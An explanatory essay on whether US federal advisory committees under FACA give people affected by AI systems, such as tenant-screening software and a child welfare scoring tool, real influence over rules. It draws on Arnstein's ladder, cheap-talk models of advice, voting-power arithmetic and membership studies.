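# Do advisory committees give affected publics real influence over AI rules?

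## What advisory committees are and how to recognise influence

A federal advisory committee is a group that the President or a federal agency sets up or uses to get advice, with at least one member from outside the US government. It may be called a task force, panel, board, council or commission, and it may advise on anything from air pollution limits to the marketing of table grapes. Most such groups come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), which governs how officials charter a committee, balance its membership, open its meetings and end it. Under FACA, a committee advises federal officials, who make the decisions.

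Governments have responded to demands for a public say over artificial intelligence (AI) partly by setting up advisory committees. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, the US Congress ordered the creation of one to cover AI as a whole, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. A committee could in principle carry the views of tenants, benefit claimants or hospital patients to the officials who write the rules for AI systems used to make decisions about them. It could also make rules that those officials had already settled look as if the public had approved them. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how committees work and a stricter definition of influence than the usual one.

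### Who creates committees, and how many exist

Congress can create an advisory committee by statute, the President by directive, and an agency on its own authority or with permission from Congress. Stuessy and Marchsteiner's (2024) briefing for Congress, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 committees in the official database for fiscal year 2023. Congress had required 58 per cent of them, presidents had required 3 per cent, and agencies had discretion over the rest.

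The total has fallen since. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* (2025) found, from preliminary government data, that about 160 committees, or roughly 15 per cent, had ended in the fiscal year to September 2025, which would leave roughly 900. In 2026 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted "more than 750" across 51 agencies. Later closures may explain the gap, or the two counts may differ in method. The group also complains that the official database has no data on terminated committees after 2024. A fair guess for the total is between 750 and 900.

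Much of the federal advisory committee system has little to do with making rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2016) reported 72,200 members in fiscal 2015, but most members and meetings dealt with awarding grants. The totals are therefore a poor guide to how many outsiders advise on policy.

### Why Congress passed FACA

By 1970 Congress was complaining that advisory committees had multiplied without any common policy on their purpose or cost, and that many met in private. A Senate committee warned in 1972 that, without public scrutiny, "subjective influence not in the public interest" could reach federal decision-makers.

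Gage (1977) wrote in *The Federal Advisory Committee System*, an early assessment of the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), that industrial interests had historically dominated the committees on environmental questions. The extreme case was the National Petroleum Council, which advised the Interior Department on energy and drew its members from most of the major oil companies. Under pressure, it added a few people from consumer and environmental interests and was then treated as balanced. Gage was a critic who chose revealing cases and did not survey every committee. But several of the examples date from after FACA was passed in 1972, so the Act did not immediately end industry's dominance of these committees.

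### How FACA works, step by step

The Department of Housing and Urban Development had three advisory committees in fiscal 2023, while the health department had 264. Suppose the housing department wanted one on the software that landlords use to screen tenants.

The department would begin with a charter setting out the committee's mission, duties, likely cost and expected number of meetings. Because the committee would be the department's own idea, the department would also have to consult the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees the advisory committee system. Before the committee could meet, the department would then have to file the charter with GSA, the relevant committees of Congress and the Library of Congress.

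FACA has no procedure for appointing committee members. Unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise, the head of the agency chooses them, and the agency may advertise for nominations but does not have to. Gage describes how the Bureau of Radiological Health advertised for three committees in the 1970s and received 39, 14 and 55 nominations, which dispelled the fear that a public call would overwhelm the staff. Most vacancies at the time were not announced. Generally, the official who will receive the advice still picks the advisers, which is odd if the aim is independent advice.

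The statute limits that power by requiring a "fairly balanced" membership, judged by the members' viewpoints and the committee's tasks. It also forbids inappropriate influence by the appointing official or any special interest. Both provisions are loosely worded, and courts have split over whether a judge can enforce the balance requirement at all. That requirement doesn't mention affected people, though regulations have at times gone further. A 2001 GSA rule required an agency founding a committee at its own discretion to plan for a "cross-section of those directly affected, interested, and qualified". GSA's *Updated rule modernizes Federal Advisory Committee Management processes* (2024) announced a revision meant to draw in people with "lived experiences" and people from affected communities. A later administration can remove such additions, and GSA's *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation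 (FMR) With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities* (2025) set out to remove whatever the statute did not require.

Once appointed, members meet when the designated federal officer, a government employee, calls a meeting. The officer also approves the agenda, attends throughout and can adjourn. The agency announces meetings in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily gazette, usually 15 days ahead. Anyone may attend an open meeting and send in comments. Agencies can close meetings that deal with classified material, personal privacy or confidential data in grant applications. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent agency that studies federal procedure, noted that 71 per cent of committee meetings in 2011, up to September, had been fully closed. This is probably due in large part to how much of the committees' work is grant review.

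The committee's papers and minutes must be open to inspection, but FACA does not require them to be posted online. GAO, Congress's audit office, has proposed requiring online publication, and the proposal was still open in February 2026. The open-meeting rules leave wider gaps. They do not cover subcommittees that report to a parent committee, as ACUS explains, or groups whose outside members have no formal vote or veto over the advice. An agency can therefore let a subcommittee do the hard bargaining in private and have the full committee adopt the result in public.

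A committee's charter lapses after two years unless the agency renews it. Congress can exempt a committee from this rule, and an agency often cannot close one that Congress created. Other committees survive only as long as the executive branch is willing to keep them, and the agency they advise does not always make that decision. Bloomberg Law found that the administration ended almost a third of the 160 committees against the agencies' own recommendations.

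### Two kinds of member

Apart from officials who sit because of their post, FACA committees have two kinds of member. Special government employees give their own expert judgement on the government's behalf. They work no more than 130 days in any 365, file a financial disclosure statement and must be free of conflicts of interest. Representatives speak for a group with a stake in the matter, such as an industry sector or a labour union. Agencies expect them to be partial and do not review their conflicts of interest.

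A tenant whom screening software has rejected five times is an unlikely choice as a special government employee because she lacks the usual credentials. If she has money at stake in the outcome, the conflict rules may also be an obstacle. A representative seat suits her better because representatives are meant to have a stake, but the agency must see a recognisable group for her to represent. Gage noticed that well-funded associations had their own systems for placing people on committees, while public interest groups depended on the government to tell them of a vacancy. Most rejected tenants have no association at all. FACA permits agencies to pay members but does not require it, and according to Bloomberg Law, some boards pay around $200 a day while others cover only travel. The tenant loses a day's wages to attend, while a lobbyist attends on salary.

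The labels can also mislead. ACUS warned agencies against appointing academics as "representatives" of their discipline, a status that exempts them from the ethics rules. A high number of representative members therefore does not prove that groups with a stake hold the seats.

Congress can require by statute that a committee include affected people. It did so for the Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines, where at least two of the nine appointed members must be legal representatives of children who suffered a vaccine-related injury or death. Stuessy and Marchsteiner quote a similar provision for a board on toxic substances and worker health, whose membership must balance the scientific, medical and claimant communities. Families and claimants do not have to qualify as experts to serve under these provisions.

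### Who the affected public is

The affected public of an AI system is the people whose lives it changes, whether or not they use it or chose it. Official language tends to blur this group with others. Gage reported that the government counted everyone who was not a federal employee as "the public", which included the oil executives. GSA's current wording is even looser. *What is FACA?* says members may bring the perspectives of consumers, technical experts, academia, business or the public at large, and people with lived experience could belong to any of these groups.

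A child welfare screening tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using in 2016 shows why the differences matter. When someone reports a family to the child-protection hotline, the software searches county records and produces a score that helps staff decide whether to send an investigator. The affected public is primarily the parents and children the tool scores, who neither operate it nor agreed to its use.

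The public is every resident of the county. They pay for the tool and may have opinions about it, but many will never have any contact with it. Stakeholders are everyone with an interest in the outcome, including the families, the software's developers, the county department, foster care agencies and the social workers' union, so an agency can fill a committee with stakeholders without including a single parent. Experts are the statisticians, paediatricians and social work scholars who can say how often the score is wrong, but they may know nothing about how an investigator's visit affects a household. One person can belong to several groups, like a statistician who grew up in foster care.

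Members of the affected public also want different things. A father whom the tool wrongly flagged will want fewer investigations, while a young woman whose abuse the hotline staff missed may want more. Anyone who says a committee has heard from affected families should be able to say which ones.

Experts do not reliably represent the people affected. In the 1970s a National Academy of Sciences panel studied black lung disease in coal miners, including its social implications. Gage found that the panel leaned heavily towards mine management and included no working miners, disabled miners or miners' widows. FACA did not cover the Academy's committees, so the balance rule did not apply. When critics complained of imbalance, the panel and its parent committee disagreed.

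### Influence, uptake and legitimation

An advisory committee has influence if officials would have made a different decision without its input. This is a harder test than whether they followed its advice.

Uptake, the share of recommendations that the decision-maker adopts, can overstate or understate a committee's influence. Suppose a panel of parents advises the county to stop feeding public-benefit records into its screening tool, and the county stops. Uptake is 100 per cent, but if the county's lawyers had decided to drop those records a month earlier, the panel had no influence. Now suppose the panel asks the county to scrap the tool, and the county keeps it but gives families a right to see and contest their scores, which nobody had planned. Uptake is zero, although the panel has changed something that matters. Officials may also soften a plan before the first meeting because they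 expect the parents to object, and this influence leaves hardly any trace.

Evidence of influence is always indirect, because nobody can observe what officials would have decided without the advice. The most persuasive evidence is a dated draft from before the advice and a final text that changed in the direction the committee urged, with no court ruling, budget cut or election in between that could explain the change. An official's claim that "we listened" is much weaker evidence, because officials have reason to say it whether or not it is true.

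The same caution applies to industry's apparent victories. Gage describes a group made up entirely of oil and shipping representatives and federal officials, which advised the Coast Guard against requiring double bottoms on large oil tankers. The advice went almost word for word into a proposed rule. This may have been capture, in which someone steers a committee's advice towards the interests of the regulated industry or of the official who appoints the committee. But the Coast Guard may have opposed double bottoms from the start, in which case the committee helped justify the rule but did not change it.

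Legitimation is the use of a committee to make a decision look accepted without letting the committee change it. This involves more than ignoring advice, since an official who shelves a report and never mentions it again gains nothing from the committee. The official must also cite the consultation, for example by telling a legislature that "we consulted affected families" after shelving the report.

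### Arnstein's ladder

The contrast between consulting people and giving them power goes back to Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen participation. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she sorted participation into eight rungs by how much power citizens held over the outcome. She did not count the bottom two (manipulation and therapy) as participation. She grouped the next three (informing, consultation and placation) as degrees of tokenism. Only the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control) gave citizens real power.

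Arnstein put rubber-stamp advisory committees on the lowest rung, manipulation. On the fifth rung, placation, citizens may advise at length, but officials keep the right to judge whether the advice is legitimate or feasible. By law, FACA committees are "advisory only" unless Congress provides otherwise, so placation is the highest rung they can reach, however well an agency runs them.

Advisory committees can still be useful, because the ladder measures formal power, and a group can have influence without it. A panel that can only advise may change a rule if it has a good argument and a receptive official. Formal power doesn't guarantee influence either, since a citizen-controlled board with no budget may change nothing. Arnstein called the ladder a simplification, noting that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc and that real programmes might need 150 rungs.

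### Four conditions for influence

Affected people have influence through a committee only if four conditions hold: they have a seat, they have information, the committee's advice includes their view, and the decision-maker acts on it. To use an invented figure, if each condition held 70 per cent of the time once the earlier ones had been met, all four would hold in only about 24 per cent of cases. This is a reason to distrust any claim of influence that rests on one condition alone.

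A seat is the easiest of the four to check and to overrate. NPR's *Trump cuts to science advisory boards have long-lasting consequences, researchers say* (2026) describes how Netia McCray, a long COVID patient, joined doctors and researchers on a federal advisory committee on the disease in 2025. She hoped to put her years as a patient to use. A few months later, she learned by email that the committee had ended without ever meeting.

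Information is likely to be the hardest condition to meet for AI. A parent on a panel about a screening tool would need to know which records the tool uses, how often it errs and for whom, and what the county could change under its contract with the developer. FACA lets the public inspect the documents that reach a committee, but it does not give the committee power to demand others.

The advice must then include the affected people's view. The median committee in fiscal 2020 had 16 members, so the only parent on a committee can speak at every meeting and still have their view left out of the report. Agencies can also set up committees in a way that makes this likely. In the 1970s, the Agriculture Department's inspection service first planned to seat consumers on its technical committees, then decided to limit them to a separate consumer committee. Its members would attend the expert panels,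 including the one on nitrites, a food preservative, but not as full members. A minority statement attached to the report would at least show an official what the outvoted member thought.

FACA is weakest on the last condition, a decision-maker who acts. When a committee that advises the President issues a public report, the President must send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction within a year. FACA puts no such duty on the head of an agency, who may adopt the advice, reject it, or leave it unanswered.

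## Theory: why officials convene committees and when advice changes a decision

Scholars disagree about why agency heads convene committees whose advice they may leave unanswered. The reason matters to a parent or tenant on the panel, because an official who wants information will treat her differently from one who wants an endorsement. Economists have instead asked when a decision-maker should believe advisers who have a stake in the decision.

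### Five accounts of what committees are for

Congress cannot watch every agency itself. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz contrasted "police patrols", in which legislators look for trouble through hearings and studies, with "fire alarms", in which they rely on citizens and interest groups to report it. *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2020) describes how Steven Balla and John Wright applied the fire-alarm idea to advisory committees. Members who see an agency's work up close can warn Congress when the agency strays from the law. Balla and Wright argued in 2000 that this works only if the members have differing interests and access to the agency's information.

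A year later Balla and Wright put more weight on "deck-stacking", in which the coalition that passes a law reserves committee seats for its own supporters, who keep a say after the coalition breaks up. Their main example was the National Drinking Water Advisory Council. A 1974 law divides its fifteen seats equally among the general public, state and local water agencies, and private organisations with an interest in water supply. Balla and Wright found that the appointments from 1995 to 1997 broadly matched the interests that had been active in the debate over the law. Their theory predicts that affected people who were organised when Congress passed the law will have much more influence than those who had no lobby.

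Feinstein and Hemel doubt that reserved seats constrain an agency much. One recent appointee to the water council, apparently in a seat for the general public, was the general counsel of a cast iron manufacturer that had been criminally prosecuted several times for environmental offences. Congress had reserved the seat, but the agency chose who filled it. The theory also leaves out committees that Congress did not create, which made up more than 400 of the 1,019 advisory committees in fiscal 2017.

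Feinstein and Hemel argue that political appointees convene committees because they otherwise depend for information on career staff, who may dislike what the appointees want to do. An outside committee gives appointees a second source of expertise and a counterweight to the staff. Data on members' political donations and on committee activity support this account. It implies that affected people have influence while their views suit the appointee and lose it when the administration changes. Even a sympathetic appointee may not be enough. Under President Obama, career staff at Immigration and Customs Enforcement thwarted the reforms that a committee on family detention centres was seeking.

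According to the simpler explanation in Doherty (2013), agency heads in technical fields convene experts because it is a cheap way to acquire expertise. If so, affected people have influence only when they know something the official would otherwise have to pay to find out.

Committees can also protect an agency's reputation. Feinstein and Hemel summarise work by the political scientist Susan Moffitt on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Moffitt argued that a panel's public discussion of a new drug warns people of its risks and spreads the blame if the drug later does harm. She found that the FDA used panels more when it was more concerned about avoiding oversight hearings in Congress.

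An agency's wish for cover could help or hurt affected people. The agency will prefer agreeable members, but a panel's approval is poor cover if everyone knows the panel could not have withheld it. A patient on the panel who might publicly refuse to approve therefore has some leverage over a risky, visible decision, though none over one that nobody outside the agency is watching. Jay Bybee, a law professor who later became a judge, wrote that committees can also be used more bluntly, to show that the key parties support a policy or to give the impression of action while the government avoids taking any. Affected people who join such a panel may do worse than if they had stayed outside and objected.

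Sheila Jasanoff, the usual authority on contested science, studied scientific advisory committees at the Environmental Protection Agency and the FDA. She argued that courts should defer to an agency when its scientific advisers support its findings, and may need to examine the findings more closely when the advisers disagree. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule would go further, letting an agency depart from an expert panel's findings of fact only if it has grounds to distrust the panel, such as too little diversity among its members. Both are proposals for judges and do not describe what judges usually do. They base a committee's authority on its expertise, which excludes most affected people. The National Academy's panel on black lung disease, which had no working miners, might well have passed as expert. Under Vermeule's exception, people in the miners' position could challenge the panel's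 make-up without having to win the scientific argument.

The capture account is the most pessimistic. *Influence and information in U.S. bureaucracy* (Karty, 2001) starts from the dilemma that government has to gather information from outside and yet resist special interests. An industry that supplies the information gains access, and the advice may drift towards what the industry wants. *Contractual Politics and the Institutionalization of Bureaucratic Influence* (Parker and Parker) treats such arrangements as implicit political contracts. On this account, affected people would lose whenever they and the industry want different things, and most often where the industry holds the data, as AI developers usually do.

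Moffitt (2014), in *Deliberate Participation*, cites an estimate that about 38 per cent of committee members in 1985 came from private industry. That share alone does not show that industry had captured the committees. Karty's own tests suggested that committees that Congress and an agency had set up together were the most vulnerable to capture. This gives some reason to doubt that Congress's involvement protects weaker groups, but the results were too weak to settle much.

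One committee can serve several of these purposes, and the purposes can change with the official in charge. Under all five accounts, a member from an affected group can influence a decision only if someone more powerful has a use for what she offers.

### When an official can believe an interested adviser

Suppose a parent advises the county official in charge of a child welfare screening tool. She knows how much harm the tool's wrong flags do to families, on a scale from 0 to 1. The official knows only that every value is equally likely. He wants safeguards exactly as strong as the harm warrants, while she wants them stronger by a fixed amount, b. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the safeguards adopted and the ones they wanted. What she says affects her loss only through the safeguards he adopts. He cannot check what she tells him or commit in advance to how he will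 respond.

Economists call this cheap talk, and Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an adviser can convey by it. They use "bias", or b, for the difference between the adviser's aims and the official's, so even a scrupulous parent can have a large one. If the official believed every figure she gave him, she would do best to add b to the true one. He would expect this and discount what she told him, so she can't credibly report an exact figure. She can still credibly tell him that the harm lies within a certain range. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the original proof, and the theorem stands.

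The bands must be such that she never gains by naming the wrong one. The official answers each band with safeguards at its midpoint. At the boundary between two bands, the parent's ideal (the boundary plus b) must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints, so that she does not mind which she gets. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a course at MIT, reduces this condition to a rule for successive boundaries:

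a(n+1) = 2a(n) − a(n−1) + 4b

Each band is thus 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest band has width w, the widths of N bands add up to Nw + 2N(N−1)b, and this must equal 1 because the bands fill the scale. Since w has to be more than zero, N bands are possible only if

2N(N−1)b < 1

With b = 0.02, the left-hand side is 0.8 for five bands and 1.2 for six, so the parent can send at most five distinguishable messages. With b = 0.1, it is 0.4 for two bands and 1.2 for three, so she can send at most two, with the cut at 0.3. The official then sets safeguards at either 0.15 or 0.65. A parent who knows that the harm is exactly 0.3 wants safeguards at 0.4, halfway between those two levels. Once b reaches 0.25, even two bands are impossible and nothing she tells him is informative.

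| Bias (b) | Most messages possible | Bands of harm she can report | Official's expected squared error, relative to no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0–0.04, 0.04–0.16, 0.16–0.36, 0.36–0.64, 0.64–1 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0–0.3, 0.3–1 | 37% |
| 0.25 or more | None that inform | 0–1 | 100% |

Even fairly crude advice is useful, because a choice of just two messages removes almost two-thirds of the official's expected error. But each message covers a wider range of harm as the harm grows. An adviser who always wants more protection can be precise about slight harms but only vague about grave ones, because an official discounts alarming reports from someone who wants him to be alarmed. Affected people need the precision most when harms are grave. A vendor who always wants weaker safeguards has the opposite problem and cannot convincingly report that a harm is tiny.

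In the model, useless advice is also always a possible outcome, however close the two people's aims are. If the official ignores whatever the parent tells him, she has no reason to make her advice informative, and he is then right to ignore it. Neither can change this alone, although both would be better off if she informed him. A committee can therefore become a formality even if nobody designed it to be one.

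### The formal case for balance

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) added a second adviser. Both advisers know the truth and speak publicly, one after the other. If both want to push the decision in the same direction, the official gains nothing by consulting both instead of only the less biased one. If they want to push it in opposite directions, the official does better by hearing both, unless both are extremists. This can be true even when neither adviser alone would have told the official anything useful, roughly because each faces a rival who would gain by correcting him. In the version published in 2001, a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can bring out the whole truth.

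This is the best formal argument for FACA's balance requirement, and it suggests that balance takes more than members from a variety of employers. Members also need to differ from the official in opposite directions. A vendor who wants no safeguards and a trade association that wants weak ones disagree with each other, but if the official leans towards moderate safeguards, both will argue for weaker ones. Adding a parent who wants strong safeguards would contribute more than adding a second vendor.

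The argument fails in several situations that are easy to imagine on an AI committee. Two extremists reveal nothing, and hearing a second adviser does not help if an extremist speaks last. An agency that appoints both its angriest critic and its most aggressive contractor may learn nothing from them, even though the panel is balanced.

Krishna and Morgan also assume that both advisers have the same perfect knowledge. In practice, the vendor knows the tool's error rates, the parent knows what an investigation does to a household, and neither can easily correct the other. Lu (2017) looked for results that still hold when advisers may observe the truth with some error. The official could then no longer learn everything, but it was still best to consult advisers with small, opposite biases. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025) shows, in a related model, that a decision-maker cannot learn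 the whole truth even from an unlimited number of advisers.

The case for opposed advisers can reverse if the official gives up some discretion. In *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, a model of delegated decisions, the person in charge prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones. FACA committees only advise, so Krishna and Morgan's result is more relevant to them. A reformer who wants to give a committee binding power would need another argument for balance, most obviously fairness.

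All this assumes the official wants to learn the truth. If he has already made up his mind and convened the committee for political cover, no mix of members will inform his decision.

### One vote in thirteen

A committee seat usually comes with a vote, but a single vote has limited influence. Suppose a committee of 13 decides its advice by majority and one member comes from the affected public. Her vote changes the result only when the other 12 split six to six. If each of them independently votes yes with probability p, the probability of a tie is 924 × p⁶ × (1−p)⁶, where 924 is the number of ways to choose six people from 12.

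When p is 0.5, she is decisive about 23 per cent of the time. When p is 0.8, she is decisive about 1.6 per cent of the time, or roughly once in 65 votes. The 23 per cent figure is based on her colleagues being evenly divided, so it is too high if the official who selected them preferred people who lean his way.

Voting power grows faster than the number of seats. If four of the 13 members came from the affected public and voted together, they would decide the result about 26 per cent of the time when the other nine each voted yes with probability 0.8. That is about 17 times the chance a single member would have. But affected people often disagree, as the wrongly accused father and the young woman whose abuse the hotline staff missed might, and when they split their votes they lose the advantage of voting together.

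The calculation leaves out persuasion, which may matter far more than the vote. Suppose the affected member opposes a proposal that each of her 12 colleagues would back with probability 0.8. The committee rejects it about 2 per cent of the time. If her account of living with the system lowers that probability to 0.6, the committee rejects it about 33 per cent of the time. The experts can also persuade her to change her vote.

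It also doesn't count dissents and publicity. A member who loses 12 to 1 can write a minority statement, and a journalist or legislator may find it more interesting than the majority's report. Other factors can reduce a member's influence. The agency may have framed the question so that the option she wanted never came to a vote, and even when her vote decides the committee's advice, the official can do something else.

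### How advice can matter without power

The best argument that advisers can influence decisions without power starts with the information they hold. If an official shares enough of a parent's aims and lacks something she knows, he has his own reasons to act on what she tells him, even if she has no power over him. She is more likely to influence how a system works than whether the county should have it at all, because their aims tend to diverge more on the second question.

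A parent can convey only so much through cheap talk, meaning claims the official cannot verify. Wolitzky contrasts this with verifiable evidence, where what someone can show depends on what is true. If the parent has a letter proving that the tool attached another family's record to hers, the official does not have to take her word for it.

An adviser can also get around the limit by making comparisons. In an example from Wolitzky, a seller has two goods and wants only to make a sale, so a buyer should ignore praise for either. But the seller does not care which one sells, so the buyer can believe the seller about which is better, and the comparison raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds. Similarly, a tenant who would always ask for more protection might be believable when she says that wrong eviction records do more damage than wrong credit scores. Wolitzky cautions that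 it is unclear how well such results hold if the adviser's preferences change slightly, and a tenant who has had trouble with only one of the two may not be neutral between them.

Affected people can also warn officials of problems early. Tenants may notice that screening software confuses applicants with common surnames long before any official has figures on it. If the agency does not listen, Congress might. Feinstein and Hemel mention a federal advisory committee that had no budget to give veterans but played a central part in persuading Congress to spend millions of dollars on research and treatment for those with illnesses from the 1990–1991 Gulf War.

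Legislators also hear from interest groups. Hall and Miler (2021) examined groups' records and interviewed lobbyists in a single case of regulation. Groups on both sides got friendly legislators to intervene with the agency by helping them with oversight work. Private interests still had an advantage over public interest groups, but their large campaign contributions did not explain it. An unpaid committee member who alerts legislators to a problem may therefore have less influence on them than industry does.

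Publishing a committee's advice also lets outsiders compare what officials heard with what they did. Feinstein and Hemel cite rulings from 2006 and 2018 in which federal judges held it against the FDA and the Commerce Department that they had not followed a committee's recommendation. Other judges have given such advice little weight, so publishing a recommendation makes it legally riskier to ignore but does not create a duty to follow it.

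Theory also gives a reason to want more than one audience for advice. Feddersen and Gradwohl's *Decentralized Advice* models advisers who each hold a different part of the relevant information. In the model, the advisers' messages convey none of it to a single decision-maker but can convey all of it when there are several. Publishing advice might have some of this effect if Congress and the courts, as well as the agency, act on it, but this is less likely if they merely receive a copy.

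Agencies close so many meetings that many committees leave a thinner record than this argument requires. Openness also has drawbacks. Bybee feared that members would be less frank in public, and Karty concluded from survey data that openness does make committees less effective.

The official can use the record too, by citing an affected member's attendance as evidence that people like her approved. A signed dissent protects her best, because anyone who reads the report can see what she refused to support.

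## Membership records of federal committees

Most of the evidence on who gets a seat comes from GSA's public database, which lists members' names, occupations and committees from fiscal 1997 onward. Researchers and auditors have studied members' politics, employers and legal status. The main studies did not count how many members were patients, benefit claimants or tenants, so the evidence on affected people is mostly indirect.

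### Members' politics

Feinstein and Hemel drew a random sample of 2,500 people from the 334,248 who served on 2,536 committees between fiscal 1997 and fiscal 2017, leaving out grant review panels. They looked each person up in a database of political donations that gives similar scores to donors who support similar candidates. Most scores fall between −2, at the liberal end, and +2, at the conservative end.

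They found scores for 1,081 people, or 43 per cent. The most common type of member was liberal under President Clinton, conservative under George W. Bush and liberal again under Obama. They estimate that new members appointed under Bush were on average 0.61 points more conservative than those appointed under Obama. That is close to the 0.63-point gap between Susan Collins, a moderate Republican senator, and Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a former chair of the Democratic National Committee. Members' politics did not follow those of the current Congress, or of the Congress that had created the committee.

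That is a large shift under a law that requires balance, but the scores of Bush and Obama appointees still overlap a good deal. If members' scores vary as much as those of donors in general, a randomly chosen Bush appointee would be more conservative than a randomly chosen Obama appointee about two times in three.

The missing scores for 57 per cent of members are a bigger problem. Only people who have made at least two donations of $200 or more can get a score, and only about 5 per cent of Americans appear in the database. A tenant who struggles to pay the rent is unlikely to be among them. If the unscored members' politics did not change between presidents, the average shift across all members would be only about 0.26 points. The study is probably most informative about well-off members and least informative about people who joined a committee because of a benefit claim.

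Donations also measure party leaning, not closeness to the people a policy affects. A landlord and a tenant may both give to Democrats, and a committee split evenly between the parties may include nobody whom screening software has rejected. The records also omit people who declined to serve, so some of the shift may come from candidates who turned down a president they disliked.

### When agencies convene committees

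Feinstein and Hemel also tested whether political appointees use committees as a counterweight to career staff. They studied policy committees in 16 cabinet-level departments and agencies, and compared the president's party with civil servants' political leanings, measured by a survey in 2007 and 2008.

Agencies with liberal staff held about 14 more committee meetings a year under a Republican president than under a Democrat (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 3 to 28). The average agency held 24 meetings a year. Agencies with liberal staff also created about 0.33 more committees a year under Republicans, against an average of 1.4. Agencies with conservative staff held about seven fewer meetings a year under Republicans. Spending showed the same pattern, but the evidence was weaker.

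These results fit the counterweight theory, but they are correlations. A president who disagrees with an agency's staff probably also plans bigger policy changes there, and might want more advice regardless of the staff's views.

The rival theories had less support, since agencies did not consistently use committees more when the president and Congress were at odds, after watchdogs or newspapers had criticised the agency, or when the agency's budget shrank. This counts against those theories as general explanations, but they may still hold in particular settings. Moffitt's evidence that committees protect an agency's reputation came from drug panels at the FDA, whereas Feinstein and Hemel looked at policy committees across the government.

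### How an agency fills the seats

GAO's *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019) describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) selects members for its advisory committees, of which it had 22 in March 2018. Staff write an outreach plan and invite nominations. They compare the candidates and draft a "membership grid" that lists their preferred members and alternates and explains the choices. Ethics officials check the financial disclosure forms of special government employees. The agency's committee managers and lawyers review the package, and senior leaders make the appointments.

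GAO checked appointments made between October 2016 and March 2018. EPA had generally followed its process, but the files for 20 people appointed to two important science committees did not include the staff's reasons. Government Executive (2019) reported that managers had asked for briefings instead. Ethics officials also had not signed off on 17 of the 74 disclosure forms GAO examined.

According to Inside Climate News' *Trump’s EPA Skipped Ethics Reviews for Several New Advisers, Government Watchdog Finds*, EPA replied that the administrator had acted within his discretion and that the change was an "enhancement" to ensure the best applicants were chosen. That may be true, but it is hard to check because, without the grids, outsiders cannot compare the people staff recommended with those the administrator appointed.

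Political screening of candidates is older than this dispute. Brown (2008), in *Fairly Balanced*, cites reports that officials under George W. Bush vetted nominees to make sure they supported the president. Brown also identifies a double standard in which officials judge experts by their professional competence and representatives by their political interests. Neither test gives much weight to what someone has learned by living under a policy. Brown would prefer agencies to select members for their "perspectives", which could come from training in microbiology or from being unemployed.

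A 1971 Senate bill would have reserved at least a third of each committee's seats for people competent to represent "the interests of the public", but the final Act dropped the quota. Even with the quota, affected people might have had no seats, since consumer lawyers could have filled the reserved places instead of consumers.

Attending also costs hourly workers wages, which limits who can serve. According to GAO's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1998), agencies paid members about $14 million in fiscal 1997. That averages roughly $380 for each of the 36,586 members.

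### Experts labelled as representatives

GAO's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004) examined how nine departments and agencies screened members, and looked closely at one committee in each. The Departments of Agriculture, Energy and the Interior appointed most or all of their members as representatives, even when they wanted independent expert advice. Representatives do not go through conflict-of-interest checks, so the departments could not be sure whether their experts had a financial stake in the advice.

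Most agencies also collected too little information about candidates' views to judge whether a committee was balanced. Only EPA consistently collected this information on special government employees and used it when choosing them. GAO did not determine whether any committee was unbalanced.

GAO made 12 recommendations to GSA and the Office of Government Ethics, which issues guidance on conflicts of interest. *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (Nazzaro, 2008), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, reported the results. The table groups the main ones.

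| What GAO recommended | Result by March 2008 |
|---|---|
| Make clear that expertise alone does not make someone a representative | Done, in guidance from 2004 and 2005 |
| Teach agencies the difference in training courses | Done |
| List each member's status in the public database, and the group each representative speaks for | Done, with data from 2005 |
| Get agencies to review existing appointments | Partly done; GSA raised doubts with agencies but issued no formal guidance |
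| Give representatives ethics training and ask about their private interests | Not done |
| Tell agencies what to find out about candidates' views | No formal guidance, but examples in training |
| Explain how each committee was formed | Partly done, through an example in training |
| State members' status in appointment letters, and the kind of advice in committee reports | No formal guidance |

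The changes that would have helped outsiders judge balance mostly failed. GSA supported them but told GAO that it had no power to make agencies comply. Some departments changed little. One still appointed mainly representatives to its scientific committees, and for some committees it listed these members as representing the committee itself. Across the government, the share of members who were special government employees rose from about 28 to 32 per cent between 2005 and 2007, while the share who were representatives fell from just over 17 to about 16 per cent.

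Such figures can improve without any change in who holds the seats. Stade (2009) wrote *Twisted Advice* for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, an advocacy group that campaigns against conflicts of interest in science. The investigation found that officials had relabelled representatives on nine Energy Department committees as special government employees. On the nuclear energy committee, the relabelled members included an employee of the industry's trade association and the only environmentalist. Stade also found that 12 of the department's 19 committees had at least one special government employee with a financial interest in the committee's subject, and that the department had issued none of these employees a conflict-of-interest waiver.

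GAO's criticism may also have made it harder for affected people to join committees. An Energy Department official told Stade that the department had responded with a directive to avoid appointing representatives to any of its committees. GAO had objected to experts' misuse of representative seats, but a ban also excludes the people those seats are meant for. A miner or a resident near a nuclear site would then have to qualify as an independent expert to serve.

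### Whose interests hold the seats

Stade's membership counts show uneven representation on some federal committees. Of the more than 100 members of the National Coal Council, which advises the Energy Department, more than 15 represented the coal industry and only one represented an organisation critical of it. On a committee about controlling nuisance wildlife, 11 of the 20 members spoke for interests that wanted to keep or expand the government's programme, and three spoke for animal welfare. A land-use council in Boise, Idaho, had three seats for grazing interests, and the members representing the general public and Native American tribes were also ranchers.

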